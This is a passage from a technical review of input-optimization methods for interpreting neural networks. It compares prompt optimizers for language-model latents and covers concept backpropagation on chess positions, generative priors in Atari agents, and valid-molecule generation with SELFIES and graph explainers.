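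The choice of helper model affects the balance between fluency and the target score. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, EPO-Assist's average cross-entropy fell from 8.46 to 5.38, and the average improvement in the target score fell from 2.18 to 1.71. The version with the smaller model won 60% of the direct comparisons because more of its sentences came within the range.

### Why two benchmarks disagree about EPO and GCG

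Graham and colleagues found that EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of the Gemma 2 2B latents they tested, while Cardoso and colleagues, using latents from the same model, found that GCG beat EPO on 63.2%. The two groups measured different things and gave GCG very different resources.

Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations and ignored fluency. Graham and colleagues discarded every result outside the 3 to 9 range, which removed about 60% of GCG's prompts but only 10% of EPO's. GCG had at least one acceptable prompt for 80 of the 102 latents. The published percentages match 73 wins for EPO, five for GCG and one tie across 79 latents. If those were the counts, GCG didn't automatically lose on latents where it had no fluent prompt. But on the other latents, only its sufficiently fluent prompts counted, even if a stronger one had been discarded.

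The filter can't explain all of EPO's advantage over GCG. Without it, EPO's activation still averaged 3.33 times the dataset maximum, compared with 2.18 times for GCG, when averaged over all prompts rather than the best prompt for each latent. The amount of search probably matters too. Graham and colleagues ran EPO with a population of eight and GCG as EPO with a population of one, so GCG tested only an eighth as many candidates if each prompt had the same number of copies.

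In Cardoso and colleagues' test, both methods had six prompts, but GCG optimized them independently, while EPO's tended to become variants of one another. EPO's penalties also ranged from 0.1 to 15, so much of its search went toward fluent prompts that earned no credit in this comparison. Cardoso and colleagues explain EPO's poor result this way.

The tests differed in other ways whose effects are hard to predict. Cardoso and colleagues used prompts of about ten tokens and measured the activation at the last one. Graham and colleagues used 36 tokens and took the highest activation anywhere in the text. When they instead optimized the average activation over the whole text, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, even with the fluency filter. One possible reason, which they didn't test, is that repeating an activating token both raises the average activation and lowers the cross-entropy, so GCG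 may get acceptable values without a penalty.

Neither percentage therefore shows which optimizer is better in general. Several independent runs without a penalty are a sensible choice for finding the highest activation, and EPO is the better starting point for readable text. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of tests and report the best activation at each level of cross-entropy.

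### Does a penalty help the search?

Cardoso and colleagues found that stronger fluency penalties led to lower activations across a set of 50 mostly difficult latents. They added the penalty to GCG, with λ set to 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, to test whether a preference for normal text could raise activations by steering the search to a better region if it was trapped among gibberish prompts.

The penalty didn't clearly make the prompts easier to understand either. In a separate study with human raters, GCG's prompts with λ = 1 were about as interpretable as those without a penalty. This result is weaker evidence about stronger penalties. The difficult latents came from the last three layers that Cardoso and colleagues studied, and activations tend to be much larger in later layers. Suppose a latent can reach an activation of 60. Lowering the cross-entropy from 10 to 4 then improves the objective by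 only 6 units at λ = 1, but by 54 at λ = 9. A weak penalty may therefore barely change the prompt, while a strong one may prevent the search from finding the pattern that activates the latent.

The timing of the penalty offers a way around this. ADAPT uses

λₜ = λₘₐₓ / (1 + exp(−s(t − tₘᵢd))),

where t is the iteration, s controls how sharply the penalty rises, and tₘᵢd is the iteration at which it rises fastest. The search can thus look for activation first and fluency later. One can also set a threshold for cross-entropy below which there is no penalty, which removes the incentive to make text ever more predictable. Cardoso and colleagues didn't run ADAPT without its penalty, so it isn't clear whether the schedule contributes to its good results.

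### Separating the prior from the feature

*Feature Visualization* describes a trade-off for images, in which a stronger prior makes the result more realistic but also more likely to mislead. This risk may be even greater for text, because a fluent sentence has a meaning, and readers can easily assume that the feature responds to it.

Thompson and colleagues' prompt for a neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B, "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap", looks like part of a report about organizations. To see which tokens mattered, they replaced each one in turn with 32 alternatives and measured how far the activation fell. Only tokens near the end had much effect, so readers can learn little about the neuron from the apparent subject of the text. In the same test, neurons in layers 12 and 17 did depend on earlier words.

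EPO-Inpainting keeps the most activating tokens and has LLaDA write most of the others to fit around them. The new words may supply context that the latent needs, but many only complete the sentence. With EPO-Assist, GPT-4o's guesses about the feature can shape the topic of the whole prompt. Measuring the activation confirms that such a prompt works, but not that the guess was right.

Sometimes the prior visibly distorts the optimized text. When researchers first ran EPO on Gemma's latents, many prompts began with fragments like "increa", "secon" and "maneu", whatever the latent. Gemma assigned these fragments an unusually high probability at the start of a text, so the penalty favoured them. Putting the standard opening of a chat message before each prompt made the first words more sensible. A bias towards stock phrases would have been harder to notice. Graham and colleagues warn that cross-entropy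 favours generic sentences and depends on the model used to compute it.

A penalty can also hide what a feature responds to. Some features respond to misspellings, broken formatting or mixtures of languages, all of which have high cross-entropy. The text that most activates these features is unnatural because of what they respond to, and a strong penalty would replace it with more normal text that activates them less. If the same pattern appears across the whole frontier, both with and without a strong penalty, the penalty is unlikely to have produced it. If the pattern appears only in the fluent prompts, replacing its tokens one by one will show whether the feature responds to it.

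## Generating legal game positions

Unlike sequences of tokens, most arrangements of chess pieces are invalid, so an optimizer for chess must first account for the rules. However, a short program can check exactly whether a concept like "the queen is under attack" is present on the board, which is harder to do for text.

### Boards as stacks of planes

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, receives a position as a stack of 8×8 grids called planes. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes 21 planes for a single position. Twelve hold the pieces, much as in the encoding from *Chess2vec*. Two record repeated positions, one shows whose turn it is, four hold the castling rights, and two count moves. All the planes except the two counters contain only zeros and ones. The version studied in the paper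 also receives the seven preceding positions, which brings the total to 119 planes.

These planes must be consistent with one another. A player can't have the right to castle if the king has left its starting square, and the earlier boards must lead to the current one by legal moves. Editing only the current board therefore gives AlphaZero an input that no legal game could produce.

Adding or removing a single piece can also change which moves are legal, or whether the position itself is legal. Suppose a white rook on e1 faces the black king on e8 with nothing between them. If it is Black's turn, Black is in check and has to respond. A pawn on e5 would block the check and free Black to make other moves. If it is White's turn, the position without the pawn is illegal, because White could capture the king, and adding the pawn fixes this. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based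 explanation methods for deep learning agents*, conclude that it is unclear how to change a position slightly while staying "close" to it, which many explanation methods require. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* adapts one such method to move pieces as well as remove them, since a board without a king is illegal.

However, the number of possible changes is small. Each square is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are 64 × 12 = 768 ways to change a single square. By comparison, a ten-token prompt to Gemma 2 2B has about 2.56 million single-token swaps. A program could run the network on all 768 changed positions, and even on all of the roughly 290,000 positions that differ in two squares.

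### Legal, reachable and likely

A constructed position can meet three standards. The weakest is that it breaks no rule that can be checked from the board alone. In chess, for example, each side must have one king, and the player who has just moved must not be in check. An ordinary chess program can test this instantly.

The next standard is strict legality, which requires that the position be reachable from the start of a game. Suppose all eight white pawns are on their starting squares and White's dark-squared bishop is on f4. This position is unreachable, although it looks normal, because the pawns on b2 and d2 have never moved and the bishop could not have left c1. The bishop can't be a promoted pawn either, because no pawn is missing.

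The strictest standard is that the position must be likely to occur in the games the network was trained on, so the positions that qualify depend on the network. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so a position that is common in human play could be rare in its training games, and vice versa. The common positions would be different again for a network trained on amateur games.

### How concept backpropagation edits a position

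Hammersborg and Strümke also developed *Concept backpropagation*, which starts from an existing input and looks for a small change that makes a concept probe report the concept. The probe reads the activations L(s) of one layer when the network receives the input s. For a yes-or-no concept it computes

P(L(s)) = σ(w · L(s) + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its training includes a penalty that keeps most of the weights w near zero. The method then holds the probe and the network fixed and minimizes

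λ₁|P(L(s ⊙ s\*)) − o| + λ₂ dist(s, s\*).

Here s\* is the change, ⊙ is the operation that applies it to s, and o is the desired output of the probe, such as 1. The first term measures how far the probe's output is from o, and the second measures how much the input has changed. Distance from a real input thus serves the same purpose as log p(x) in the general objective.

In chess, the change consists of two binary masks. One, s⁻, marks pieces to remove from occupied squares, and the other, s⁺, marks pieces to add to empty squares:

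s ⊙ s\* = (s − s⁻) + s⁺.

The masks have to contain only zeros and ones, so the method trains them as binarized layers, a use of the straight-through estimator. The distance is

dist(s, s\*) = c(s ⊙ s\*) + ‖s⁺‖₁ + ‖s⁻‖₁.

The last two terms count the added and removed pieces, so moving a piece counts as 2. The term c is the output of a legality classifier, a separate neural network trained to tell legal positions from illegal ones. It should be low for legal positions. A program that checks the rules would be more accurate, but its yes-or-no answer has no gradient. The classifier's output changes gradually, so the optimizer can use its gradient to move toward positions that the classifier accepts.

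The result depends heavily on the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Suppose the probe's output is 0.1 and adding a rook raises it to 0.9. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the first term falls by 0.8 but the extra piece adds a penalty of 1, so the best choice is to change nothing. With λ₁ = 10, the first term falls by 8, which outweighs the penalty, so adding the rook is better. The paper doesn't give the weights for chess, but it shows the effect of changing λ₂ on pictures of clothing, where the concept was how light the garment is. Changing λ₂ from 0.1 to 0.75 and then to 5 produced very different images from the same original.

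### Rooms, bedrooms and loops

The method's results on a network trained on housing statistics help in interpreting the chess results. The concept was bedrooms per person. In all five printed examples, the optimizer lowered the number of people per household, as it should. In three it also raised the number of bedrooms, but it raised the total number of rooms too, which is not part of the ratio. In one case, rooms rose by 9.0 and bedrooms by only 1.6, in the units of the data. Hammersborg and Strümke take this as a sign that the network's representation of the ratio is entangled with total rooms. The inputs here are continuous, so a failed discrete search can't explain the change in total rooms.

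On images, changing the pixels directly mostly added faint noise that produced the desired probe output. So they used an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short vector and rebuilds it, and optimized the vector instead. This worked for all the samples they show, including handwritten digits, where the concept was whether the digit contains a closed loop. But many of the new digits looked very different from the originals.

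### Threats to the queen

The network for six-by-six chess comes from *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2022), which used small versions of chess so that such experiments would need less compute. The concept was a threat to a queen.

The method succeeded in most cases, though the paper doesn't give a success rate. Three of the paper's four examples succeed, and failures were more common in chess than with the other kinds of data. Many of the new positions contain changes that seem unrelated to the queen. In one position that is otherwise a good example of the concept, the optimizer removed White's leftmost rook and Black's leftmost knight.

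These extra changes could mean that the network's representation of a threatened queen involves more than the queen and its attacker, as with the rooms and bedrooms. Hammersborg and Strümke strongly suspect that they instead arise because a discrete space is hard to search under so many constraints. The failures support this explanation, since an optimizer that sometimes can't produce a threat at all probably leaves other flaws too.

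The objective penalizes every added or removed piece, so in the best possible solution each change must either bring the probe closer to its target or make the classifier more confident that the position is legal. To find out which, one can undo each change separately and measure both outputs again. If putting the rook back lowers the probe's output, the rook matters to the probe. If it lowers the classifier's confidence, the optimizer removed the rook to raise that confidence. If neither output gets worse, the removal is a leftover from a poor search. Two changes may also cancel each other out, so it would be worth undoing them in pairs. This test needs only a few runs of the network per position, but the paper doesn't report one.

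An exhaustive search would be another good comparison. A six-by-six board has at most 432 single-square changes and about 91,000 two-square changes. A program could discard those that break a rule, run the network on the rest, and find the smallest change that satisfies the probe. If the irrelevant pieces then disappeared, that would mean the optimizer had caused them.

A change that affects the probe's output may not affect the network's choice of move, because the probe can pick up information that the network stores but doesn't use when choosing.

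### What the legality classifier guarantees

The classifier can't guarantee a legal position, partly because the objective only adds a penalty for illegality. If c lies between 0 and 1, as a classifier's output usually does, this penalty is no larger than the penalty for one extra piece. Suppose adding one piece would create the threat but make the position illegal, while a legal solution requires three changes. The illegal solution has a distance of 2 and the legal one a distance of 3, so the optimizer should return the illegal one even if the classifier is perfect. A larger weight on c would fix this.

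A larger weight doesn't help when the classifier is wrong. Even if the classifier accepts only 1% of randomly chosen illegal positions, following its gradient to lower c can lead the optimizer to the ones it wrongly accepts. Gradient ascent on an image classifier produces coloured noise in much the same way. The paper doesn't give the classifier's error rate, and a rate measured on ordinary positions would be a poor estimate of the rate on optimized ones.

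The classifier can still guide the search, as long as a program checks the final position against the actual rules. The program catches a missing king or an impossible check, but not every unreachable position. To guarantee that a position is reachable, one could start from a real game and let the optimizer make only legal moves. This builds validity into the representation, as some notations for molecules do. But pieces then disappear only through captures, so a small change to the board might take many moves or be impossible.

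### Probes on unfamiliar positions

The probe has the same weakness as the classifier, because it also learned from ordinary positions and the optimizer moves away from them. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, measured how well probes work on positions that are legal and sensible but unfamiliar. They collected 240 positions from high-level games of Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. Experts labelled 40 positions for each of six concepts. The network was a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead, but plays Chess960 much worse.

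The table shows the accuracy of the best of their three kinds of probe, trained on standard chess:

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advance of the kingside pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advance of the queenside pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% |

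Accuracy fell by 4 to 11 points for every concept. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns and doesn't understand the concepts. That may be right, but the drop could also come from the probes. A probe trained on standard chess can learn to associate outposts with familiar arrangements of pieces that are rarer in Chess960. Probes trained on Chess960 alone did no better on outposts, at 72.5%, but they had only 240 training positions.

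Either explanation is a problem for concept maximization. If probes lose accuracy on positions from real Chess960 games, they are probably even less reliable on a board with several arbitrary pieces added or removed, so a high probe output is weak evidence that the concept is present. A person or a program can check whether a queen is really threatened, and a false positive at least reveals a fault in the probe. Concepts like centre control cannot be checked as exactly.

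The same optimization could also give quite different positions depending on which layer's activations the probe uses, because accuracy was typically between 70% and 85% in the early layers and fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18.

### Explaining with real positions

One way to avoid all these problems is to use only positions from real games. McGrath and colleagues avoided gradients in AlphaZero for this reason, since its training inputs contain only zeros and ones apart from the move counters. They took 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games and measured how each neuron's activation z varies with each entry x of the input:

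cov(z, x) = E[zx] − E[z]E[x],

where E is the average over the positions. The result is positive if the neuron tends to be more active when that piece is on that square. They drew all the positive values on one board, with stronger colours for higher values.

This picture can mislead, and it is not itself a position. One neuron in the first layer is active when there are pieces on d3, e3 and f3 with empty squares in front of them. Its picture also includes rooks on a1 and a8, but the neuron receives input only from the 3×3 block of squares centred on e4, so the rooks can't affect it. They appear because this arrangement mostly occurs in certain openings, before the rooks have moved. Neurons in later layers receive information from the whole board, so we couldn't use the architecture to rule out the rooks for them.

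The measure also gives higher scores to common pieces. If a piece is present in a fraction p of the positions, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average activation with and without it. A piece that is present half the time and raises the activation by 1 scores 0.25, while one that is present 1% of the time and raises it by 10 scores about 0.10. An optimizer would choose the second piece, so each method could be used to check the other.

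Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), used whole positions instead. They searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that might represent ideas unknown to human players, and kept only those that were new compared with human games and that they could teach to another network. For each remaining concept, they chose prototypes, real positions in the top 2.5% by concept score. Four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

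This is a demanding test of an explanation, because the examples have to help people with positions they haven't seen. But with only four players, it is hard to tell whether they learned the concepts or just got used to AlphaZero's style and this kind of puzzle. Nobody has tried this test with optimized positions.

### Testing a label with a rule

Top examples can also suggest a wrong label. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Poupart labels one latent "rook threat" based on the boards that activate it most, and states that the latents and boards shown are cherry-picked. Such examples can't show how often the label fails.

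Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, turned feature labels into rules that a program can check. They studied a newer version of Leela that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and decomposed its layers into sparse features similar to the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They labelled each feature from the squares that activate it most in Lichess games. Then they measured precision, the share of the feature's activations for which the rule holds, and recall, the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active.

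| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Squares that one's own bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Opponent's piece that one's own pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Check that forces the loss of a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |

The feature in the last row does not activate in nearly nine out of ten cases that fit its label. Lin and colleagues explain low recall by feature splitting, in which several narrow features share one broad concept. If so, the label is too broad for this feature, and a list of top examples would not have revealed this. Lin and colleagues chose the features in the table because they could interpret them, so these figures don't describe the network's features in general. Three chess players also rated, from 1 to 5, how consistent the activations of various features were.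 The sparse features averaged about 4 and ordinary neurons 2.05.

They also removed features from the computation to see which moves became more or less likely. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. The researchers traced the mistake to features related to defending White's pawn on g2, which the network seems to weight too heavily. Experiments like this show how a feature affects the network's choice of move, which cannot be learned from real or optimized positions that activate the feature.

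### Hiding pieces from the network

Hammersborg and Strümke's *Information based explanation methods* describes a method that hides as many pieces as possible while the network still chooses good moves, rather than adding pieces until a feature responds. A second network, the masker, receives the whole position and gives each piece a probability of staying on the board. The method draws a random mask from these probabilities, and the playing network receives only the pieces that remain. Both networks train together to reproduce the move probabilities of a full-strength Leela network, with a penalty on the number of pieces that stay. The paper calls the map of the masker's probabilities an information importance map.

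Boards with missing pieces, even missing kings, are illegal, but this matters less here because such boards are typical of the playing network's training data. However, the explanation applies to this new network, not to the original Leela, which has never received such inputs.

Hammersborg and Strümke describe the map as guaranteed to show the information that the playing network uses, because hidden pieces don't enter the network. The guarantee doesn't cover what the network can infer, and it can sometimes work out where a hidden piece is. In a puzzle with a checkmate in one move, the map gave a low importance to the king under attack. The king stood on a common square next to a rook, so the network could probably guess its location. When the researchers moved the king to a less likely square, its importance rose. The masker receives the full position, so it could also pass on information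 through its choice of which pieces to leave visible. Hammersborg and Strümke acknowledge that the method may obscure information rather than remove it.

### Learning what game states look like

*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) uses a model of likely states to steer the search in Atari video games and a driving simulator. None of the chess methods above does this. The inputs are images, so small changes are possible, but most images are not states of the game. Plain activation maximization produced images unlike anything in the game, even with the usual techniques for making optimized images more natural.

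They trained a generative model on 10,000 frames recorded while the program played. It compresses a frame s into a distribution over 100 numbers and rebuilds the frame ŝ from them. An ordinary model of this type tends to blur small objects, which is fatal in a game like Pong, where the ball is a few pixels wide. They therefore gave more weight to the parts of the image that affect the program's choice of action, and added the penalty

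‖A(s) − A(ŝ)‖²,

where A is the program's output. The rebuilt frame thus has to look right and also lead to the same decisions. To construct a state, they searched the space of compressed frames for one that minimizes a target T, such as the value of the best available action, plus a term that keeps the search near the centre of that space, where most real frames are.

One test of the generative model was to have the program play using rebuilt frames instead of real ones. In Pong, the program scored 14 points with both, but −8 when an ordinary model rebuilt the frames. In Q\*bert, its score fell from 64 with real frames to 31 with rebuilt ones, so the generative model was losing information the program needed. Any Q\*bert state the model constructs may therefore reflect gaps in the model as much as the program's preferences.

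The constructed states revealed faults in the trained program. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air. In states that maximized the value of an action, the submarine often had very little oxygen left, whichever action it was, although going up was the only sensible one. This suggested that the program hadn't learned to surface. When the researchers watched it play, they found that it did die mostly by running out of oxygen.

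They also trained a driving program in a simulator where pedestrians crossed carefully, and looked for states in which it expected a low reward. The states they found contained traffic lights and other cars, but no imminent collisions with people. They concluded that the program didn't recognize the danger, and in a second simulator with distracted pedestrians it ran people over. The generated images alone couldn't support this conclusion, because the generative model had learned from the first simulator, where people rarely stepped in front of the car. It might have been unable to produce such a scene even if the program would have expected a low reward there. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) describes a related method that looks for the smallest change to a state that leads to a different action, and its images also contain some artifacts. A generative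 model can keep the search near familiar states, but when something is missing from the results, only a test in the game can show whether the program or the generative model is responsible.

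## Generating valid molecules

An optimizer that edits a chessboard can propose an illegal position, which a program then has to catch. Chemists have a notation in which every string describes a molecule that obeys the bonding rules, so every output is valid without a check. It is harder to make sure that the molecule is typical and that it explains the network, and the methods below differ mainly in how they handle these two problems.

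### Molecules as graphs and as strings

A molecule is a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A computer can store it in two tables. In the first, each row is a one-hot vector that marks one atom's element. The second, the adjacency matrix, has a row and a column for each atom, and each entry gives the bond between two atoms: 0 for none, 1 for single, 2 for double and 3 for triple.

The main hard rule is that no atom can exceed its valence, the number of bonds it can form when a double bond counts as two. In simple organic molecules, valence is four for carbon, three for nitrogen, two for oxygen and one for fluorine. A graph satisfies the rule if no row of its adjacency matrix adds up to more than the corresponding atom's valence. Hydrogen atoms, which chemists usually leave out of the notation, take up any unused bonds.

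SMILES turns the graph into a string by traversing it atom by atom. Parentheses enclose side branches, and a pair of matching digits marks two atoms whose bond closes a ring. In CCCC1CCC1CC, for example, the two 1s mark a bond between the fourth and seventh carbons, which closes a four-atom ring.

Since these marks come in pairs, changing one symbol at a time often breaks the string. *Deep Molecular Dreaming* (Shen, Krenn and colleagues, 2020) describes an optimizer that is turning this ring into the plain chain CCCCCCCCCC. On the way, it is likely to produce a string such as CCCC1CCCCC, which doesn't describe any molecule because the 1 that opens a ring has no second 1 to close it.

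A string can also be grammatical but break the valence rule, like CO=C, where oxygen has three bonds. One of the invalid variants of MDMA in *Self-Referencing Embedded Strings (SELFIES)* differs from the drug only in having fluorine in place of nitrogen. Fluorine can form only one bond, but here it is bonded to two carbons.

A network that reads SMILES strings will compute an output for all of these. Shen and colleagues point out that the optimization may then reveal what the network has learned about the syntax of strings rather than about molecules.

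### A notation without invalid strings

SELFIES removes both kinds of error. A program reads the string from left to right and keeps track of how many bonds the latest atom can still form. Each symbol specifies an atom and a type of bond, and the program weakens the bond if there isn't enough valence left. *SELFIES and the future of molecular string representations* (2022) compares a SELFIES string to a small computer program that builds a valid graph when it runs. For the string [F][=C][=C][#N], the steps are:

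1. [F] places a fluorine atom, which can form one bond.
2. [=C] specifies a carbon with a double bond. Fluorine can't form one, so the program uses a single bond. The carbon has three bonds left.
3. [=C] adds another carbon, this time with the double bond. The new carbon has two bonds left.
4. [#N] specifies a nitrogen with a triple bond. Only two bonds are available, so the program uses a double bond.

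The result is FC=C=N, a molecule called 2-fluoroethenimine.

Branches and rings don't need matching marks either. The program interprets the symbol after a branch marker as the length of the branch, and the symbol after a ring marker as the number of atoms to count back. If the atom at the other end of a ring has no free bond, the program leaves the ring out.

Random changes to the SELFIES string for MDMA always gave a valid molecule. With DeepSMILES, an adaptation of SMILES, only 35.1% of strings were still valid after one change and 9.8% after three. SELFIES also covers real chemistry well, and its developers used it to encode and decode 72 million molecules from the PubChem database.

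They also trained autoencoders on QM9, a database of about 130,000 small molecules. With SMILES, only a small fraction of the compressed space decoded to valid molecules, but with SELFIES the whole space did. Any method that uses a SELFIES autoencoder as a generative prior can therefore search the whole space without reaching points that decode to invalid molecules.

The guarantee covers only the bonding rules, so a generated molecule may be unstable or impossible to make. A small change to the string can also change the molecule greatly. The string [C][C][C][C] is butane, but replacing its second symbol with [F] gives fluoromethane, because fluorine's only bond is already used and the program ignores the symbols after it.

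Several strings can describe the same molecule. For example, [F][C][=C][=N] also gives FC=C=N. A network that takes these strings as input may make different predictions for the two, so an explanation of its behaviour on one string may not hold for the other.

### PASITHEA

Shen and colleagues' method, PASITHEA, uses gradients to modify molecules written as SELFIES strings. They trained a network with four fully connected layers of 500 units to predict logP, the logarithm of the ratio of a substance's concentration in octanol, an oily liquid, to its concentration in water. They used the 10,000 smallest molecules in QM9 as training data, with logP values from the chemistry software RDKit. They then fixed the network's weights and changed a molecule's one-hot encoding to bring the predicted logP closer to a target.

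When the optimization started from exact one-hot vectors, they stopped being one-hot after the first step and it had difficulty converging. The researchers replaced every 0 with a random number between 0 and an upper limit, typically set between 0.5 and 0.9. Decoding each position by its largest entry still gives the starting molecule, because the 1 remains the largest. But the other entries are now closer to 1, so a much smaller change to the vector is enough to change the molecule. The method worked in both directions with a limit of 0.9 but could not optimize the molecules with a substantially lower one.

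The table shows the results for all 10,000 molecules:

| | Original molecules | Target of +3 | Target of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logP | 0.36 | 1.52 | −0.29 |
| Lowest logP | −2.12 | −1.18 | −3.10 |
| Highest logP | 3.22 | 4.29 | 1.81 |

On average, the molecules moved 44% of the way to the high target and 19% of the way to the low one. Some ended up outside the range of the original data. The shortfall may be partly due to a rounding gap between the blended vector and the decoded molecule, as with softmax relaxations of text.

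### What the added nitrogen shows

Shen and colleagues also looked at how individual molecules changed. The optimizer often added nitrogen and, less consistently, fluorine. In one sequence, a molecule with one nitrogen atom became one with two and then three. In another, the molecule kept getting shorter. They conclude that the network recognizes nitrogen as a sign of low logP and follows deliberate strategies. (The caption for the nitrogen sequence gives a higher logP as the target, which contradicts this reading, so that example is hard to use as evidence.)

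The pattern is clearer in the simplest molecules, where it is reasonable evidence that nitrogen lowers the network's prediction. It also fits how RDKit computes logP, using an empirical formula by Wildman and Crippen that sorts atoms into classes and adds up a fixed contribution for each atom. A network could learn much of this by counting atoms, and gradient steps on such a sum would naturally repeat the same substitution without anything like a strategy.

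The pattern doesn't show that the network learned a general rule, since every starting molecule came from its own training set. It also doesn't explain why the optimizer introduced nitrogen rather than oxygen, which also tends to make molecules more soluble in water. The notation could be partly responsible. Nitrogen can form three bonds, so it can often replace a carbon atom without disturbing the rest of the molecule, whereas fluorine cuts off whatever follows it. To test this, one could make every possible single-atom substitution in molecules the network hasn't seen and compare the predictions. If oxygen lowered them just as much, the preference for nitrogen would come from the optimizer or the notation.

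### Following gradients on the graph

Valence rules can also be built into a graph representation, without using strings. In *Using GNN property predictors as molecule generators*, Therrien, Sargent and Voznyy (2024) let the optimizer control only the bonds, which then determine each atom's element. An atom with four bonds becomes carbon, one with three becomes nitrogen and one with two becomes oxygen.

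The adjacency matrix has to contain whole numbers, but ordinary rounding has a gradient of zero. They replaced it with

round(x) + a(x − round(x)),

where a is a small number. With a = 0.1, for example, an entry of 1.3 becomes 1.03. It is nearly a single bond, and the gradient is 0.1 instead of zero. The method also penalizes atoms with more than four bonds and blocks steps that would add a bond to an atom that already has four. A further term keeps the proportions of the elements near the QM9 average, to make the molecules more realistic.

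The network predicted the energy gap between a molecule's highest occupied and lowest empty electron orbitals. Therrien and colleagues generated 100 molecules for each of three target values and stopped each run when the prediction was within 0.01 electronvolts (eV) of the target. They then computed the gaps with density functional theory, a standard method of quantum chemistry. The network's average error was about 0.8 eV on these molecules, compared with 0.12 eV on ordinary test molecules.

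The optimizer can find structures that the network misjudges, which is a weakness for designing molecules but useful for explaining the network. Many of the molecules with the largest errors contained a bond between two oxygen atoms. In one group, the network predicted a gap of about 9.3 eV, but a calculation that doesn't depend on the network gave around 8 eV, an error that accurate predictions on the test set would not have revealed.

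### Growing a graph for a class

Most explanation methods for molecules target a classifier's output instead of a numerical property. The classifiers are graph neural networks, in which each layer updates each atom's vector using its neighbours' vectors. The network then combines the atoms' vectors into one embedding of the molecule and predicts a class from it. A common test case is MUTAG, a small dataset of compounds labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Chemists associate such mutations with carbon rings and nitro groups (NO₂).

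Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, build a graph one edge at a time, starting from a single atom. A second network chooses whether to connect two existing atoms or attach a new one. These choices are discrete, so the gradient of the classifier can't train the second network. XGNN uses reinforcement learning instead, which makes choices more likely if they earn a high reward. The reward for the new graph G is

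R = [p(G) − 1/ℓ] + λ₁ · mean of [p(G′) − 1/ℓ] + λ₂ · R_rules.

Here p is the probability of the target class and ℓ is the number of classes, so the first term is positive if p is above chance. The graphs G′ are ten random completions of G, which show whether the new edge is a good basis for further growth. R_rules is negative if the graph breaks a rule, for instance by giving an atom more neighbours than its valence allows. When the total reward is negative, XGNN undoes the step.

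For the mutagenic class, the generated graphs contained carbon rings and nitro groups, as a chemist would expect. For the non-mutagenic class, they often contained chlorine, and the classifier always predicted this class for combinations of chlorine, bromine and fluorine. But when Yuan and colleagues started from other atoms, XGNN also produced graphs with chlorine that the classifier called mutagenic. They suggest that this may reveal a limitation of the classifier. It also shows that the first set of explanations was misleading, since a reader would have concluded from them that chlorine alone determines the prediction. Yuan and colleagues add that the graphs may not be real compounds, because the rules check only each atom's number of neighbours.

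### Staying near the class average

Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, avoid both the second network and the handwritten rules. They learn a probability for every possible edge and a distribution over elements for every atom, and use the Gumbel-softmax so that gradients reach these probabilities. The objective is

φ(G) + μ · cos(ψ(G), ψ̄).

φ is the classifier's score for the class before the softmax, ψ(G) is its embedding of the graph, and ψ̄ is the average embedding of the training graphs in that class. The second term takes the place of log p(x) in the general objective. It needs no knowledge of chemistry, but it doesn't enforce any either. Further penalties limit the number of edges and encourage the graph to stay connected.

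On MUTAG, Wang and Shen's method generated graphs that all had a class probability of 1.000, and it took 12 seconds per class, compared with 128 for XGNN. The mutagenic example had five nitro groups. Without the similarity term, the method produced a graph with a much higher score but no nitro groups. Wang and Shen argue that this graph is far from real data, so we can learn little from it about how the classifier treats real molecules. That is a fair point, but the same result means that the nitro groups appeared because the similarity term pulled the graph toward the average mutagen, not because they maximized the score.

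So it was important that Wang and Shen tested the nitro groups separately. They took 1,000 random graphs, attached five groups of three atoms to each, and varied how many of these were nitro groups:

| Nitro groups | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of "mutagenic" | 0.016 | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.241 | 0.600 | 0.929 |

The classifier does respond to nitro groups, and it responds more strongly when there are more of them. But the random graphs were not molecules, so the numbers may differ for nitro groups attached to a real carbon ring.

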